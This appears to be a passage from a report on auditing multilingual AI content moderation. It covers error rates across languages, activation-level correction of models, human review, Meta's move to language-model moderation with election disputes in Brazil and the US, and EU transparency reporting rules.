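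Even when a model's error rates are equal across languages, its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is lower where hate is rarer. Suppose a model misses 10% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in both languages C and D, and that 10% of posts are hateful in C and 1% in D. Among 10,000 posts in each language, the model correctly flags 900 in C and wrongly flags 900, so half its flags are right. In D it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 990, so only 8% are right. If moderators remove every flagged post, they will remove one harmless post for every hateful one in C and eleven in D.

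Raising the threshold in language D could also make half the flags there correct. With the same bell curves as in language A, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5%, and the model would miss about half the hate. Speakers of D would face fewer wrongful removals but get much less protection. When hate is more common in one language than in the other, no threshold gives both the same miss rate, false-positive rate and precision unless the model makes no errors.

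Setting a threshold for each language also requires labelled posts in that language, some to choose the threshold and others to test it. The languages where models label content worst usually have the fewest labelled posts.

### Correcting the model's internal signals

When a model separates texts badly, the remedy has to improve the separation itself. RoSh, which Ahmad and colleagues published in September 2026, does this for judgements of whether a claim is true, without changing the model's weights or the claim.

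A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. In one study, a simple classifier trained on these numbers to tell true claims from false ones reached an AUC of 0.871 for Arabic claims in Llama 3B, although the model's own answers were at chance (0.523). The activations contained much of the information needed to judge the claims, but the model did not use it in its answers.

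RoSh assumes that the information lies in a different direction in each language, and that the last step of the model reads only the direction used for English. The researchers ran 750 claims through the model in English and in the other language, then calculated the average activations in each and the rotation that best aligned the two sets. When a new claim arrives, RoSh adjusts its activations at up to three layers:

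*h*′ = (*h* − *μ*<sub>language</sub>)*R* + *μ*<sub>English</sub>

*h* is the activation, each *μ* is a language's average and *R* is the rotation. The paper's toy example, reduced to two dimensions, shows the effect. The model scores a claim by its first coordinate. In English, true claims lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so true claims score 2 and false ones score −2. In Arabic, true claims lie at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3), so both kinds score 4 or 6. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), moves (4, 7) to (−1, 2). Rotating the result a quarter turn clockwise gives (2, 1), the position of its English counterpart.

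The table gives AUCs on 750 claims that the researchers had held back, for four of the eight models.

| Model | English | Seven other languages, before | Seven other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.829 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.809 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.865 |
| Llama 70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.883 |

RoSh reduced the average gap with English across all eight models from 0.046 to 0.011, closing 75% of the gap on average. Accuracy outside English rose from 72.7% to 75.7%. Of the claims that a model judged correctly in English, the share it got wrong in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%. English results did not change, and the largest loss in any language was 0.005.

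The restriction to a rotation and a shift seems to matter. A more flexible mapping, fitted to the same claims, scored 0.786, below the 0.820 of the unmodified models. Matching claims with the wrong translations before fitting reduced the score to 0.621. The two smallest models accounted for most of the improvement, since the larger ones had little gap to close. Some languages stayed far behind. Arabic rose only from 0.585 to 0.674 in Mistral 7B and from 0.642 to 0.658 in DeepSeek 67B.

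RoSh needs the same claims in both languages and access to the model's activations, so it cannot be used with services that return only an answer. The researchers tested it only on translated claims with a one-word verdict. Using it for hate speech could impose English-speaking standards where people disagree, because it would align the model's judgements with its English ones. Factual claims do not raise this problem, since their truth does not depend on the language.

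### Using a panel of models

If three models each mislabel 20% of posts and their errors are independent, their majority label is wrong only 10.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is still wrong 20% of the time. A majority vote therefore helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and models from different developers can still make the same ones. Claude and GPT-4o agreed with each other on media bias much more than they agreed with people, and both PolyGuard and the large Qwen3Guard model performed close to chance on Hindi written in Latin letters.

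In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) used nine models from eight laboratories to place 80 parties in the Middle East and North Africa on up to 16 political scales. The models agreed closely (alpha 0.86), but Gara stresses that shared errors would produce the same agreement as correct answers, and humans have not yet validated the scores. In an early pilot, giving one model documents to cite changed its placements more than switching to another model did. The models may therefore have agreed partly because they had absorbed similar background material.

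The models' disagreements were more informative. In the cases where they disagreed most, about two-thirds of the disagreement came from differences in interpretation. For instance, after a party had overthrown a government, some models took "the regime" to mean the old government and others the new one. A panel of models can find such gaps in a codebook cheaply, though it also multiplies the cost of every label. Few researchers use panels in the related task of grading other systems' output. Of the 33 multilingual studies that *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed, only one combined the verdicts of several models.

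### Sending doubtful cases to native speakers

Native speakers are still better than many systems at telling hate from harmless content that resembles it. In Sabadin and colleagues' tests, individual annotators were reliably better than the system in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. No study here measures how much a review queue narrows the gap between languages, but other results show what it would cost and what it would miss.

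The queue for human review is longest in the languages the model labels least well. Du and colleagues' figures imply that, for the same number of texts, the queue would be more than twice as long in Tamil as in English. If a platform gives both languages the same number of reviewers, Tamil speakers will wait longer for decisions.

Reviewing only low-confidence labels also misses mistakes that the model makes confidently. A platform can also send reviewers texts on which several models disagree, or whose label changes when the text is translated. In Kara-Isitt and colleagues' Urdu data, reviewers would see about one text in six because of label changes in translation, even with the best models. Neither check finds hate that every system overlooks in both the original and the translation, so reviewers should also see a random sample of posts that nobody flagged. Difficult cases need more than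 one reviewer, so that one person's strictness doesn't become the standard for a whole language.

### Local norms or one global rule

All these remedies need a standard for what counts as a correct label, and people disagree about whether it should be the same everywhere. Supporters of local norms point to evidence that labels match some countries' judgements better than others'. A single standard tends to be one country's standard, often an American one. Local people also know things that a global rule cannot list, such as why a joke about New Year in Cologne is hateful in Germany. A platform that ignores local judgement will remove posts that hardly anyone in the country objects to and keep others that most people there find hateful.

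Supporters of a single rule answer that a post can reach every country at once, and that users should not lose protection when they cross a border. Researchers also need a single definition of hate to compare how much of it there is in different countries. The most serious objection to local norms is that the majority's view can override a minority's. If a tenth of a country's people belong to a group, and only they see a post about them as hateful, most members of a panel of ten randomly chosen annotators will label it hateful only about once in 7,000 panels. A larger panel makes that even less likely.

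A model that labels content by the local majority's standards can wrongly flag what minorities write and miss abuse against them. For example, a model trained to match the American annotators with more racist beliefs would miss more anti-Black abuse and flag more African American English. Basing the list of protected groups on local law is an imperfect safeguard, because it leaves out any group the law does not protect.

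Separating the meaning of a post from the rule applied to it resolves much of the dispute. Local speakers, including members of the group concerned, are the best judges of whether a phrase is a slur, a joke or a quotation. A common rule can then determine whether a post with that meaning is allowed. This suits research across countries particularly well, because researchers can use the same definition everywhere while local speakers interpret each text.

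Even when everyone understands a post, they may disagree about whether it is hateful, as with the one praising Uganda for fighting "violent homosexuality". A platform then has to decide whose objection counts. A common rule that protects the people under attack is the safer choice, because they are the ones a local vote is most likely to overrule. A researcher can instead report the share of each group that called the post hateful.

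## Checking the systems that platforms use

An auditor can run the tests described so far on any model that takes a text and returns a label. Platforms seldom let outsiders test their moderation systems this way, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish, what their staff tell journalists, and indirect tests. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the most instructive case because it is quickly replacing human reviewers with language models and its decisions are in dispute in several countries.

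### What Meta has announced

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules. It said it would deploy each one only after it had consistently outperformed the current methods. It also said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang and code words. Meta gave no error rates for any language. The 98% figure may also include people who speak both Luo and Swahili even if the systems handle only Swahili.

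By June, Meta had replaced human reviewers with language models for about half of review requests, and it was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. These figures come from Financial Times reporting, summarised in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta says that in its tests the models found 10% more violations than people did and made 13% fewer errors.

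Some employees describe the change differently. In The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the same newspaper report, an insider says the models still remove or hide harmless posts. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), staff also complained that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies.

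In November, employees told the Guardian that the systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that they should leave up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Their testimony is a good reason to test the systems in other languages, but it is weak evidence of how large the problem is, because the employees are anonymous and the published accounts include no error rates.

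### Why an average cannot settle the dispute

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints can both be true. In this invented example, human reviewers make mistakes in 10% of decisions in every language, and a new system replaces them:

| | Decisions | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by the system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main languages | 900,000 | 90,000 | 72,000 | −20% |
| Other languages | 100,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | +50% |
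| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 87,000 | −13% |

The company could truthfully announce 13% fewer mistakes, even though speakers of the other languages now face 50% more. The total number of violations found can also hide worse results in those languages. If the system found 15% more violations in the main languages and 35% fewer in the others, it would still find 10% more overall.

These numbers are only examples of what is possible given Meta's averages. There is some evidence that Meta's results do vary, at least between kinds of content. In March it reported that early systems had cut mistakes on adult sexual solicitation by more than 60%, far more than the 13% average reduction it later reported. Unless the tests differed greatly, the systems must have improved less on other content, or got worse.

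Meta also does not say in its public statement what counts as a mistake. According to heise, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If it used similar decisions as the correct answers in its tests, any bias the models learned from reviewers would not count as a mistake.

### Restrictions on political accounts

In autumn 2026, Meta restricted several political accounts during election campaigns and blamed errors in its systems. The best-documented dispute is in Brazil, where President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the electoral court on 10 October that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, through biased algorithms and AI restrictions. Five days later, the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. It then found Meta's first response insufficient and gave the company 24 hours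 to prove that it had restricted neither candidate.

The order does not establish that Meta's systems were biased. According to a report in the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, cited by Wallace, Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and attributed the problems to technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later said it had been treated unfairly too. By early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta, and federal prosecutors had filed a separate civil suit.

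Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined Meta's explanation. But a technical error can affect one candidate more than another without anyone intending it. That would still be differential error, and it could harm a campaign. To check for differential error, the court would need to know how many posts and accounts Meta had restricted for each candidate, how many of those restrictions were wrong, and how much each campaign had posted.

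In one of the campaign's examples, Meta's automatic translation had turned "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") into "Flávio future president!!" The error affected what readers saw, and it does not show that Meta's moderation system misread the comment. However, a system that labelled posts from such translations would classify an attack as support.

In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on 17 October, at the height of a national day of action. A Meta vice-president first blamed an unusual amount of activity, such as posts and comments. A day later, he said security systems had detected a Claude tool (Claude is Anthropic's AI model) reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation concerns the content of the coalition's posts, so the case is weak evidence about content labels. The coalition also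 said it had received reports of Meta suppressing posts about No Kings and early voting, but this remains an allegation. Meta also restricted a Florida Senate candidate, which it blamed on an error.

The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The increase could be partly due to more people reporting takedowns to the group, and the totals do not show how many takedowns were wrong.

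Meta rejects the charge of political bias. It told the Guardian that everyone is subject to the same rules and that "any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless". Even when the rules are the same for everyone, though, a system can apply them more accurately to some people's posts than to others'.

### The figures Meta has published

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, as its main global figure. At the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The report's overview gives no figures by language. If a language accounted for 1% of enforcement actions and half of those were correct, it would lower Facebook's global figure by only 0.4 points.

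Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a second figure, which sounds far better but measures something else. The company says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted during one quarter of 2025. This share would be small even if many removals were wrong, because most posts are harmless and nobody tries to remove them. Meta counts hundreds of billions of pieces of content per quarter, and 0.1% of every 100 billion is 100 million.

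A change in how human reviewers judge content can look like a change in the content itself. According to the same page, the measured share of adult nudity on Instagram rose in late 2025, which Meta attributes to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers label the samples. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If the measuring system and the enforcing system both miss hate in some language, the measurement will understate how much hate remains in that language.

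Meta has published error figures by language only for the European Union, where the law requires them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the EU's new common format, which cover July to December 2025. It found that only Facebook and Instagram, out of eight large platforms, reported accuracy, precision and recall for all 24 official EU languages. These figures predate the March 2026 announcement, so they are a poor guide to the systems Meta has introduced since.

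### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to publish indicators twice a year of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires them to report accuracy, precision and recall, along with the number of moderators who know each language at an upper-intermediate level or better. A moderator who speaks three of the languages is counted once in each, so adding up the figures would overstate the workforce.

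Few platforms followed the instructions fully. The table combines the breakdown that each platform provided with its overall precision and recall.

| Platform | Breakdown provided | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| TikTok | By country | 97.6% | 93.8% |
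| Snapchat | By country | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (user content) | By country | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | None | 96% | 93% |

In another passage, Trujillo and colleagues say that LinkedIn's breakdown is by country. Snapchat said that it does not generally track the language of its content. Country is a poor substitute for language, because the figure for Germany combines posts in German, Turkish, Arabic and English.

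The table cannot be used to rank the platforms, because they may calculate recall differently. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements, which suggests that it used a different method for each. The regulation requires platforms to report the recall of "automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the harmful posts that stayed up, and each platform chooses how to estimate those. Platforms must describe their methods, so an auditor should read the description before using the number. Comparing languages within one platform's report is safer if the platform used the same method for each language.

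Accuracy is the least useful of the three measures, because harmful posts are rare. Facebook reported 100%, after rounding, alongside a recall of 52%.

Even a figure for a single language can hide errors in political and social content, because spam makes up so much of what platforms remove. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives these totals for the EU in the first half of 2025:

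| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.94 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 94% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 15% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 49% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.68 million | 11% |
| All removals | 23.80 million | 81% |

Spam accounted for 56% of automatic removals and hateful conduct for about 2%. If a language had the same mix and every automatic removal for hate were wrong, precision across all automatic removals would fall by only about two points. The regulation calls for separate figures for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, so hate and spam may be reported separately. If one language model replaces many classifiers, the figures could combine the two.

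### Languages the law leaves out

The reporting template covers the EU's 24 official languages. It has no row for Arabic, Russian, Ukrainian or Hindi, though many people in the EU post in them. It also omits Catalan and Basque, as well as Luxembourgish and Turkish, which have official status in Luxembourg and Cyprus respectively. The law applies to services offered in the EU, so a platform's figure for Portuguese may not reflect how well its system works in Brazil.

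Platforms count a mixed-language post under the predominant language of the part that breaks the rules. For a German video with English subtitles, a violation in the speech counts as German, one in the subtitles counts as English, and one in both counts under both languages. If only the images break the rules, the video counts under no language. A sentence that switches between German and Turkish would count as German if German predominates and be left out if Turkish does. Platforms do not have to report mixed posts separately, so their figures cannot be used to tell whether code-switching causes errors.

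The law is weaker still on groups and parties. Platforms should, "where possible", describe how accuracy varies between groups, such as demographic categories. They must report how many decisions they reversed after a complaint, but they don't have to break that number down by language.

### Records and data access

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million of these records from the eight platforms for the second half of 2025. The records give the grounds for each decision but do not include the post or any way to trace it, so an outsider cannot check whether the decision was right.

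The records also make it hard to tell which decisions a machine made. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their six-monthly reports, but they marked no decision in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, even though it made them almost instantly. Using the database to compare human and automated decisions would therefore give meaningless results for these platforms.

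Article 40 of the law gives researchers a way to get data that the public cannot see, which could include the posts themselves. Trujillo and colleagues note that researchers have faced substantial barriers to access in practice. According to a news report carried by techyes, the Commission found Meta's and TikTok's procedures for getting public data burdensome, but an official ruling was still pending and the companies could challenge the finding. For an audit across languages, the most useful data to request would be a random sample of posts in each language, including posts that no system had flagged, with the platform's decision on each.

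### Testing a closed system from outside

Without such data, an auditor can post test cases and see how the platform handles them. The safest cases are harmless posts that resemble hate, like those in the HateCheck suites, because they expose nobody to abuse. If native speakers have prepared matching versions in each language, the share of these posts that the platform removes gives a false-positive rate for each language.

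Misses are harder to measure, because posting real hate would harm the people it targets. Auditors can instead report existing posts that native speakers consider clear violations and record which ones stay up. This tests how the platform responds to reports, but it cannot give an overall miss rate because the sample excludes posts the platform had already removed.

A removal does not prove that a language model misjudged the text, because Facebook also limits how fast accounts can post and removes copies of material it has removed before. Twenty similar test posts from one new account could trigger either system, so auditors should spread the cases over several accounts, vary the wording and assign languages to accounts at random. They should also track how many people see each post, because an audit that counted only removals would miss posts whose reach was reduced. Facebook reduced the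 reach of about 48,000 posts in the EU for hateful conduct in the first half of 2025. Test accounts may break a platform's rules, so auditors need legal advice before starting.

Chatbots are easier to test, because anyone can send them the same question in many languages. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a conference paper from February 2026. They sent sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages and routed their connections through 12 countries, so they could separate the effect of language from that of location. Given the same statements about German politics, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or gave a restricted answer more than 50% of the time when the connection went through India, about 35% through Germany and about 29% through Brazil.

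They counted outright refusals separately from "soft moderation", such as evasive answers or heavy disclaimers. Soft moderation was much more common in Zulu (24.9%) than in German (14.3%). But German had the most outright refusals, so the gap was smaller when both kinds were counted (33.8% for Zulu and 27.6% for German). An auditor who counted only soft moderation would have overstated the difference.

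The study's estimate of soft moderation also depended heavily on the system used to detect it. The researchers' own classifier flagged 53.9% of replies, while Gemini and ChatGPT flagged about 16%. The classifier counted a reply as moderated if it disagreed with a hateful statement and defended the people attacked, but many readers would consider such a reply appropriate. The researchers checked the classifier's overall accuracy by hand, but even if that accuracy is high, it could still be less accurate on Zulu replies.

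The study does not show how these models would label posts, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss an insult may still classify it correctly. It also tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its design is still useful for a platform audit, because a platform may also treat the same post differently depending on where the user is.

The study also found that DeepSeek's online service moderated 41.4% of replies about religion in China, compared with about 24% for a copy of the same model run on the researchers' own computers. A test of a company's downloadable model is therefore weak evidence about the version on its platform, so auditors should test the service that people use.

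The active-audit method from Hartmann and colleagues can reduce the number of queries in an audit. It trains two small models to imitate the audited system's scores on the texts tested so far, one with the largest gap between two groups that those scores allow and the other with the smallest. The auditor then submits the texts on which the two models' scores differ most, and stops when their estimates of the gap are close enough. The reduction is smaller when the auditor needs only a rough estimate. Hartmann and colleagues needed 148 queries to estimate the gap in AUC to within 0.05 for a commercial model, compared with 212 for ordinary sampling.

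Using fewer queries would help on a social network, where each query is a public post. But the method requires a numerical score for every text, and a platform shows only whether it removed the post. It also requires a large pool of labelled texts (about 50,000 in each of the published tests), which few languages have. The method would suit an auditor or regulator with access to the platform's scores.

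### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions independently, already has some access to Meta's new system. On 1 October 2026, the Board opened an inquiry into language models in content moderation. It says in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it will draw on this early, confidential access. It plans to publish guidance for all companies and has asked the public how to test and audit such systems.

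The Board lists better moderation in low-resource languages among the potential benefits, along with fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users. This is plausible, because where a platform had no classifier for a language, even a mediocre model could find abuse that nobody would otherwise have caught. Moderation could then improve for that language's speakers and still be far worse than it is in English.

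The gain also depends on what the model replaces. Speakers will probably be better protected if Meta adds a model in a language that had almost no moderation, but they may be worse off if the model replaces skilled native-speaking reviewers. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from a civil-society network, warns that Meta's cuts to its safety teams will most affect politically precarious communities in the Global South. The Board mentions the risk of bias and invented output, and says that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. It has also called for independent oversight and for enough data to assess performance accurately.

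### What a platform would have to disclose

For outsiders to judge whether a moderation system is fair across languages, the platform would have to publish:

- the miss rate and false-positive rate in every language it moderates, with the number of posts behind each figure and a margin of error;
- separate rates for hate, harassment, political content and spam, and for each country where a language is widely spoken;
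- how it drew the test posts, including how many came from a random sample of posts that nobody had flagged;
- who decided the correct labels, which countries they came from, how many people judged each post, how often they agreed, and whether a model helped them;
- the error rates of human reviewers on the same posts in the same language, so that others can check a claim such as "13% fewer mistakes";
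- how it treats dialects, mixed-language posts and languages written in more than one script, and how often it cannot identify the language;
- the model, written policy and threshold used in each language, with the date of every change;
- the number of native-speaking reviewers, the waiting time for an appeal and the share of decisions reversed, by language;
- during elections, the number of restrictions on each party's accounts, how many were wrong, and whether a content label, a posting limit or a security system caused them;
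- a way for independent auditors to submit their own texts privately and receive the label and score that the live system would give.
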